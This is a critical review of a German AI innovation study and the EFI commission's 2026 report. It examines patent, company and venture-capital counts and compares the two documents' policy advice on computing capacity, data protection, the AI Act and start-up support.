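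The study used generative adversarial networks as a search term for papers but not for patents. WIPO found 2,370 patent families on these networks in 2023, compared with 881 on large language models. It also found 1,931 generative AI families published in two or more jurisdictions that year, more than ten times the study's count. WIPO's definition differs from the study's, but a gap this large suggests that the study missed most international patents on generative AI.

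To count as industrial AI, a patent application had to contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI" along with a term such as "computer vision", "robotics" or "automation". An application for a robot that learns with a neural network would not count if it contained neither "artificial intelligence" nor "AI". The printed list of search terms also includes the misspelling "object recogintion", which would have matched almost no applications if the researchers used it in the search.

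There are so few filings that a handful of companies can change the whole curve. Weber and colleagues interpret a decline in the industrial series as a pandemic slump in China and note that generative AI had no such slump, but both series are too small to support much of an explanation.

### Who files in Germany

Large companies file most of Germany's AI patents. These were the ten largest applicants from 2020 to 2022:

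| Applicant | AI filings | All filings | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 293 | 3,789 | 8% |
| Robert Bosch | 220 | 4,504 | 5% |
| Siemens Healthcare | 107 | 417 | 26% |
| Volkswagen | 53 | 1,137 | 5% |
| Bayer | 40 | 498 | 8% |
| Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft | 36 | 1,162 | 3% |
| BMW | 35 | 1,753 | 2% |
| SAP | 33 | 204 | 16% |
| IBM Deutschland | 29 | 460 | 6% |
| NEC Laboratories Europe | 29 | 108 | 27% |

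The table's figure for Siemens excludes 21 filings that the study lists under Siemens Healthineers. Together, the Siemens businesses have 421 filings, about a quarter of the German total. IBM Deutschland and NEC Laboratories Europe belong to American and Japanese groups, but their filings count as German.

Weber and colleagues also ranked applicants with at least five AI filings by the share of their filings that involved AI. In Germany, the medical technology company Metamorphosis, with 45 employees, comes first at 50%, and the share falls to 15% by tenth place. The top ten all have shares of at least 83% in the United States and at least 71% in China. Many of these American and Chinese applicants are small or young, such as the American company Arize AI, with about 120 employees, and the Chinese company Infervision Medical Technology, with about 200. The researchers conclude that start-ups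 and spin-offs play a larger part in bringing AI research to market in the United States and China than in Germany.

That may be right, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. The ten Chinese applicants together filed 62 AI applications, less than 1% of China's total, and the ten American ones filed 116, just over 1% of the US total, so big companies could still dominate AI patenting in both countries. A large country also has more small companies, which makes extreme cases more likely. But country size cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea has fewer than twice as many filings as Germany and its ten applicants are all at 83% or more. The researchers put Japan in the same group, but only one Japanese company on the list exceeds 71%, and the tenth, Fujitsu, is at 17%.

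### Inventors abroad

More than 30% of the latest German AI patents have co-inventors in other countries, compared with about 15% of all German patents. Germany's rate is higher than that of the United States, China, Japan or South Korea. Inventors in the United States took part in 32% of Germany's joint AI patents from 2020 to 2022, followed by those in China with 7.2%, Switzerland with 6.9% and France with 6.3%.

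The American share of China's joint patents fell from 75% in 2015–2017 to 50% in 2020–2022, although the number of joint Chinese-American filings rose from 86 to 166. China's joint papers with the United States show the same pattern.

A patent with inventors in several countries can come from a single company, as when Siemens engineers in Germany and the United States develop something together. Large multinationals file many of Germany's AI patents, so part of the high rate of international co-invention probably reflects how these companies organise their own research.

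### Counting AI companies

Weber and colleagues took their company data from Crunchbase, an American database that collects information on start-ups for investors. In February 2025 it listed 47,723 AI companies worldwide. The researchers included every company that Crunchbase classes under AI, whether it develops its own language models, like Mistral AI in France, or builds AI into other software, like SAP.

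The United States had 21,719 AI companies, the EU-27 9,709 and Germany 1,980. Germany had the most of any EU country, and 31% of its AI companies were no more than five years old, slightly above the EU average of 28%. It ranked seventh among individual countries, or eighth in the study's ranking, which counts the EU as a country. The chapter's summary places Israel ahead of Germany, although Israel had 1,276 companies.

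China's figure of 4,500 companies comes from the country's industry ministry, because the researchers considered Crunchbase's count of 2,128 too low. They did not adjust any other country's figure, and the ministry may define an AI company differently. With Crunchbase's count, China would drop from second place among individual countries to sixth, just ahead of Germany.

The ten largest entries in the study's chart add up to 52,397 companies, or 50,025 using Crunchbase's number for China. Both totals are higher than the number of companies the database supposedly lists for the whole world.

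Crunchbase covers its American home market in great detail. It also relies heavily on company websites, so a company that advertises its AI prominently is more likely to be counted as an AI company. Still, it includes companies that the patent rankings miss. Helsing, which develops AI for the military, and the translation company DeepL head the Crunchbase ranking of German AI companies, but neither is among the ten largest German patent applicants or the ten with the highest AI share.

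EFI also commissioned a count from ISTARI.AI, a company in Mannheim, and published it as study 7-2026. Kinne (2026), in *ISTARI Insights Report*, analysed the websites of about nine million organisations in five countries. A program picked out those whose sites contained many AI terms. AI agents then checked a sample and removed organisations that merely used AI or wrote about it. They also separated "AI-native" organisations, whose business depends largely on AI, from those that build AI into existing products. Kinne extrapolated the results to all the organisations the program had found.

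| | Crunchbase | Kinne: all AI organisations | Kinne: AI-native only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21,719 | 34,076 | 8,762 |
| Germany | 1,980 | 11,570 | 2,333 |
| United Kingdom | 3,985 | 11,532 | 1,956 |
| China | 4,500 (ministry) | 4,116 | 1,429 |

France had 3,718 AI organisations in Kinne's count, 794 of them AI-native.

Germany has half as many AI companies as Britain in Crunchbase, but slightly more AI organisations in Kinne's count. Much of this discrepancy is probably due to coverage. Kinne analysed two million German organisations, but only 1.2 million British, 1.1 million Chinese and 600,000 French ones, and warns that the availability of company data varies by country. AI organisations make up 0.58% of those analysed in Germany and 0.95% in Britain. These percentages are not fully comparable either, because a database that includes more businesses such as bakeries and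 plumbers will show a lower share of AI companies.

The program found 24,307 German organisations that wrote about AI to a relevant extent, but based on the check of a sample, fewer than half of them qualified as AI organisations. Crunchbase's figures could contain many similar false hits, since Weber and colleagues only spot-checked the companies' descriptions.

Kinne characterises Germany and France as countries where existing companies tend to integrate AI. Germany has four organisations that integrate AI for every AI-native one, compared with about three in the United States, but Britain's ratio is higher still, at almost five.

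### Venture capital

The 2026 study also compares venture capital for AI start-ups, using OECD figures based on data from the company Preqin. American start-ups received by far the most. Among the European countries shown for 2024, Britain came first, followed by Germany and Sweden.

American investment rose steeply until 2021 and then dropped, which Weber and colleagues again presume was due to the pandemic. Zimmermann's figures for Germany point to another cause. Investment in German AI start-ups rose from €1.25 billion in 2020 to €3.5 billion in 2021, during the pandemic. It fell to €1.5 billion by 2023, after interest rates began to rise in early 2022.

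## From the findings to advice for the German government, 2022 to 2026

EFI uses Fraunhofer ISI's counts in its yearly reports to the government. In 2022 it used figures from Fraunhofer ISI's key-technologies study to show that Germany and Europe lagged behind the leading countries in many key technologies, above all digital ones. According to Weber and colleagues, EFI examined AI more closely in 2024 and concluded that Germany and the EU were outside the leading group and risked falling further behind. The 2024 report appeared before Beckert and Kroll published the ISI keyword list, so its AI figures probably use a different definition of AI.

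EFI's *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026) is the AI chapter of the report that the commission gave Chancellor Friedrich Merz on 11 February 2026. The chapter's figures on papers, patents and AI companies come from Weber and colleagues. EFI made its own calculations from Epoch AI's data on notable models and computing clusters. It took data on spending and venture capital from the OECD, and data on companies' use of AI from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

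EFI avoided some of the study's mistakes about the share of generative AI in Chinese, German and Italian papers. It also compared computing power by the number of AI chips, converted into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, instead of using the list of supercomputers. The AI facility in Jülich has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s and the one in Bologna about 6,000, which makes the large lead the study gives Italy look even more doubtful.

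### Strong in research, weak in products

EFI concludes that Germany and the EU are strong in research, mediocre in patents and comparatively poor at developing innovative products. Germany ranks fifth among individual countries in papers and patents, and seventh in notable models and companies. A drop of two places is not much to build a diagnosis on. The distance to the leaders is more informative:

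| | Germany | Compared with the United States | Compared with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 14,415 | 27% | 11% |
| Transnational AI patent applications, 2020–2022 | 1,709 | 19% | 20% |
| AI companies, 2025 | 1,980 | 9% | 44% |

Germany falls further behind the United States with each step from research towards the market, as one would expect from EFI's diagnosis. Relative to China, its position improves with each step, partly because many Chinese applicants seek patents only at home and because China's company figure comes from a different source. The American comparison also depends on the Crunchbase database. In Kinne's count, Germany has 34% as many AI organisations as the United States, a higher ratio than for papers.

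The data on notable models fit the diagnosis better. EFI counts 24 from the EU for 2023 to 2025, including 11 from France and 9 from Germany. The United States and China were both well ahead. Most of the German models came from research institutions, often working with American partners, as the Technical University of Berlin did with Google. The only German companies that produced any were DeepL, deepset and Bosch. But the size of Germany's gap with France is uncertain, since Weber and colleagues found a much larger one for 2022 to 2024. The two periods are only a year apart, so the counts probably use different methods or versions of Epoch AI's list.

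Spending is probably the best evidence for EFI's view. The OECD estimates that AI-related spending in 2023 was 0.53% of GDP in Germany, 0.75% in the EU and 1.22% in the United States. Germany spent 49% of its total on research and development, or about 0.26% of GDP, which is more than the EU average of 0.19% and not far below the American 0.35%. But it spent only about 0.27% of GDP on data and equipment, compared with 0.56% in the EU and 0.87% in the United States.

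Small, medium-sized and large German companies all use AI at rates above the EU average. The share of German companies with ten or more employees that use it rose from 11.6% in 2023 to 26% in 2025. These surveys do not distinguish between a clerk asking a chatbot for help and AI agents running a factory. Still, they suggest that Germany's main weakness is in building AI products.

### The study's assessment of Germany

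Bernd Beckert of Fraunhofer ISI and Matthias Weber of AIT wrote chapter 5 of the study, which turns the findings into policy options. The chapter begins with Germany's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and risks. To assess these, they used the study's own counts, press reports, a 2024 OECD report on AI in Germany, an interview with the OECD's lead expert on AI, and a workshop with more than ten experts in June 2025.

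They see Germany's strengths in basic research and in large industrial companies that develop AI for their own fields. The health system is also catching up, because 2024 laws and the 2025 electronic patient record have begun to connect data from separate systems. Germany had 687 AI start-ups in 2024, 35% more than a year earlier.

Germany's weaknesses are mostly in money, computing power and data. The four largest American technology companies planned to invest about $300 billion in AI in 2025, and Germany has no company on that scale. Its AI start-ups raised $1.2 billion in 2023, or about $1.7 million each. Research is slow to reach the market, although Beckert and Weber concede that for AI this claim is supported only by surveys, not by scientific studies. Public bodies and companies share little of their data, and federal and state programmes overlap.

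Beckert and Weber see opportunities in new data centres, open-source models and specialised AI for industry and medicine. The risks include uncertainty about regulation, promised money that never arrives, high energy use, and a technical leap that makes today's investments obsolete.

Beckert and Weber list Europe's diversity as an opportunity but its fragmentation as a risk. They count Germany's many AI strategies as a strength but the incoherence of those strategies as a weakness. They also count Germany's part in notable models as a strength, whereas EFI uses the same kind of data to show that the country lags. Germany's seventh place can support either view, depending on whether one compares the country with the world or with the United States.

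The researchers draw five priorities from these findings: computing capacity, practical use, access to data, trustworthy AI, and research beyond generative AI. They chose these topics because the topics recurred in the analysis, but this is weak evidence of importance because the researchers also wrote the analysis's headings.

### Research and large models

The policy options rest mainly on two expert workshops and on case studies of other countries. Beckert and Weber think that neither Germany nor Europe can currently lead in general-purpose models. They suggest funding research into possible successors to generative AI, such as hybrid AI or AI in robots, and supporting open-source and language-specific models. They also suggest planning for the collapse of an AI bubble.

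EFI also wants research that could produce the next breakthrough, but it is more ambitious about today's models. It wants the government to fund a partnership of private European companies to build an open-source foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. The EU and its member states would be permanent customers, because such a model needs constant development to stay competitive.

The counts support the view that Germany is far behind in large models, but they cannot show which research will produce a breakthrough or whether a subsidised model would catch up. The publicly funded European models Teuken-7B and EuroLLM-9B have seven and nine billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), while leading commercial models have more than 500 billion. EFI does not say how much its proposal would cost, so it is hard to judge whether the partnership would be large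 enough to matter.

Beckert and Weber expect language models to become a commodity and companies to compete mainly on how well they adapt them. This would suit Germany, with its specialised industries. The prediction seems optimistic as long as the best models keep improving quickly, because a company that adapts a weaker model starts at a disadvantage.

### Computing capacity

In *Künstliche Intelligenz muss in die Anwendung kommen* (2026), the press release for the report, the EFI commission calls the lack of computing infrastructure a central bottleneck. It wants the EU to provide 10% to 15% of the world's computing capacity within five years, with private companies building much of it. Germany would have to speed up permits and expand its power grid, since connecting a data centre can take up to seven years.

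The EU had planned five "AI gigafactories", data centres that would each have the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips and cost an estimated €3 billion to €5 billion. Beckert and Weber ask whether several countries should run each one together from the start. EFI is more worried about whether the gigafactories can cover their costs, because the chips last only three to five years and electricity is expensive in Germany. It recommends building them in stages, choosing sites on economic grounds and limiting how long operators must provide free capacity for public uses.

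EFI does not derive its 10% target from any count. It found about 26,000 H100 equivalents in Germany, but its data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's large data centres, too few to tell how far the EU is from the target. Weber and colleagues themselves doubted that computing power explained much of Europe's weakness in models. It is also unclear who would use the new capacity, since, as EFI points out, companies like OpenAI and Google use much of the American capacity and Europe has no equivalent companies.

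More data centres may still be worth building, since companies need them to run AI as well as to train it. But this is a judgement about future demand, and the size of the target is a political choice.

### Access to data

EFI's advice differs most from the study's on data protection. Beckert and Weber mostly recommend making better use of existing law. They propose that data protection authorities write protocols for sharing data, and that the government could order public bodies to publish non-sensitive data. They also favour data trustees, which manage data for several parties, and federated learning. With federated learning, several hospitals could train a model together without sharing patient records, because they exchange only the model's parameters.

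EFI supports data trustees and similar techniques but also wants to change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR forbids the use of personal data unless a specific permission applies. For generative AI, EFI suggests allowing developers to use the data as long as they do not misuse them. EFI considers it almost absurd that American companies successfully sell models in Europe that were trained without following the GDPR.

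The counts of papers, patents and companies provide no evidence for or against this proposal. EFI relies on legal and technical experts, and on the example of German research models that were released months late because of legal concerns, and then only under a licence that excludes commercial use. These cases show that the law can hinder AI development, but not how much of the gap with the United States it explains. The French company Mistral built a model with up to 675 billion parameters under the same regulation. The OECD, echoed by Beckert and Weber, complains that Germany interprets data protection law very cautiously. Germany could change its interpretation without waiting for a new European law.

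### The AI Act

Beckert and Weber also differ from EFI in emphasis on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They write that there is no empirical proof that the Act slows innovation, and that it could speed innovation up instead. In their view, the immediate problem is that companies do not yet know which technical standards they must meet.

The most concrete proposals concern the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which is to supervise AI. It should get the expertise and budget to test with companies how they can comply, and the results should be used in developing the European standards. Sectors with their own plan and enough staff could leave its central supervision. Finland and Sweden already rely on existing sector authorities.

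EFI wants the government to press for a simpler AI Act in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Under the package, the start of the duties for high-risk AI would depend on when the standards were ready, instead of being automatic in August 2026. Critics in the European Parliament and civil society feared that the package would weaken fundamental rights.

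### Companies and coordination

For industry, Beckert and Weber recommend regional networks of researchers, suppliers and users, as in France and the Netherlands. They also want more growth capital, more recruitment of AI experts, help for smaller companies, and public bodies acting as early customers. They recommend that one federal ministry lead on AI and that the federal and state governments agree on who does what. A forum like the Netherlands AI Coalition could bring together ministries, researchers and companies. They also advise Germany to combine its own programmes with EU money more often, as Finland did with the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

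The case studies offer useful ideas but weak evidence that they work. Some of the "good practice" examples, such as Britain's Sovereign AI Unit of 2025 and the India AI Mission, were too new to have shown results. EFI also reports that there are no robust evaluations of the effect of public AI funding.

EFI adopts the idea of public bodies as customers and gives more specific advice on start-ups. It recommends that authorities use direct contracts of up to €100,000 more often to buy innovative services from start-ups. It also wants the government to fix the taxation of employee shares, since employees can owe tax on shares before earning any money from them. EFI supports a "28th regime", a set of EU-wide company rules that firms could choose instead of national law. In 2025, EU investors put $13.1 billion of venture capital into AI and American investors put in $119.8 billion, which supports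 the concern about capital.

EFI's list contains nothing on a lead ministry, a national forum or the recruitment of experts. It also has no specific measures to help ordinary companies adopt AI, despite the press release's heading, "AI must be put to use", and the chapter's promise of recommendations on broad economic use. Under the heading on application, the list covers only the public sector.

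Both documents call for a European approach because no single member state can pay for the necessary infrastructure. EFI would also like the EU to form a third centre of AI with Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. It found no notable German model developed with a partner from another EU country, which shows how little European cooperation there is. It is unclear whether more cooperation would produce better models.

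### What the government has done

Most of the government's measures were under way before EFI delivered its report, so they are not responses to it. The 2025 coalition agreement promised to invest heavily in AI capacity and to try to bring at least one gigafactory to Germany. The Hightech Agenda Deutschland, the government's research and technology programme, sets aside about €1.5 billion for AI and includes the €100,000 limit for direct contracts with start-ups.

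In November 2025, 13 EU countries began a joint project on industrial AI, which the German economy ministry coordinates. Germany is contributing €1 billion, and companies have been able to apply since December 2025. The project is meant to develop new foundation models as well as specialised ones for industry, so it already covers part of what EFI and the study recommend. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, has started an initiative called Next Frontier AI to support a new generation of AI companies.

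In September 2025, the digital ministry presented a draft law to implement the AI Act. It gives the Bundesnetzagentur the central role but leaves specialist authorities, such as the financial regulator BaFin, in charge of their sectors. This is close to what Beckert and Weber propose.

The government announced about €5 billion for the national AI strategy for 2018 to 2025, but according to EFI, only €2.8 billion had gone to specific projects by the end of 2024. Under an EU regulation of December 2025, the EU pays at most 17% of the investment in a gigafactory, and the participating states pay at least as much as the EU. If the EU paid the full 17%, the national share would be at least €510 million to €850 million, or between a third and more than half of the Hightech Agenda's AI money.

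### Fraunhofer's own interest

Fraunhofer ISI belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, which receives public research money and could benefit from some of the advice. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft was Germany's sixth-largest AI patent applicant from 2020 to 2022, although its 36 filings were only 2% of the German total. Two other Fraunhofer institutes ran OpenGPT-X, the project that developed Teuken-7B. Beckert and Weber cite this model as a success and an example of good practice, and they quote the head of one of the two institutes on how to bring AI into companies. They also recommend more research funding, more support for open-source models and research to accompany AI projects, all of which could bring work to Fraunhofer.

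The study states that EFI had no influence on the text, but this does not rule out influence from the interests of the institutes that wrote it. However, AIT shared the work, and the study includes criticism of Fraunhofer's own field. It describes the transfer of research into practice, which is Fraunhofer's main job, as a German weakness, and reports the criticism that the national AI strategy puts too much weight on research. EFI's members, who include economists at the research institutes RWI and ZEW and a professor at the Technical University of Munich, then wrote their own recommendations. The institutes' interests are a reason to check the praise for Fraunhofer's projects against other sources, but they hardly affect the rankings, which anyone with access to the same databases and search terms could recalculate.
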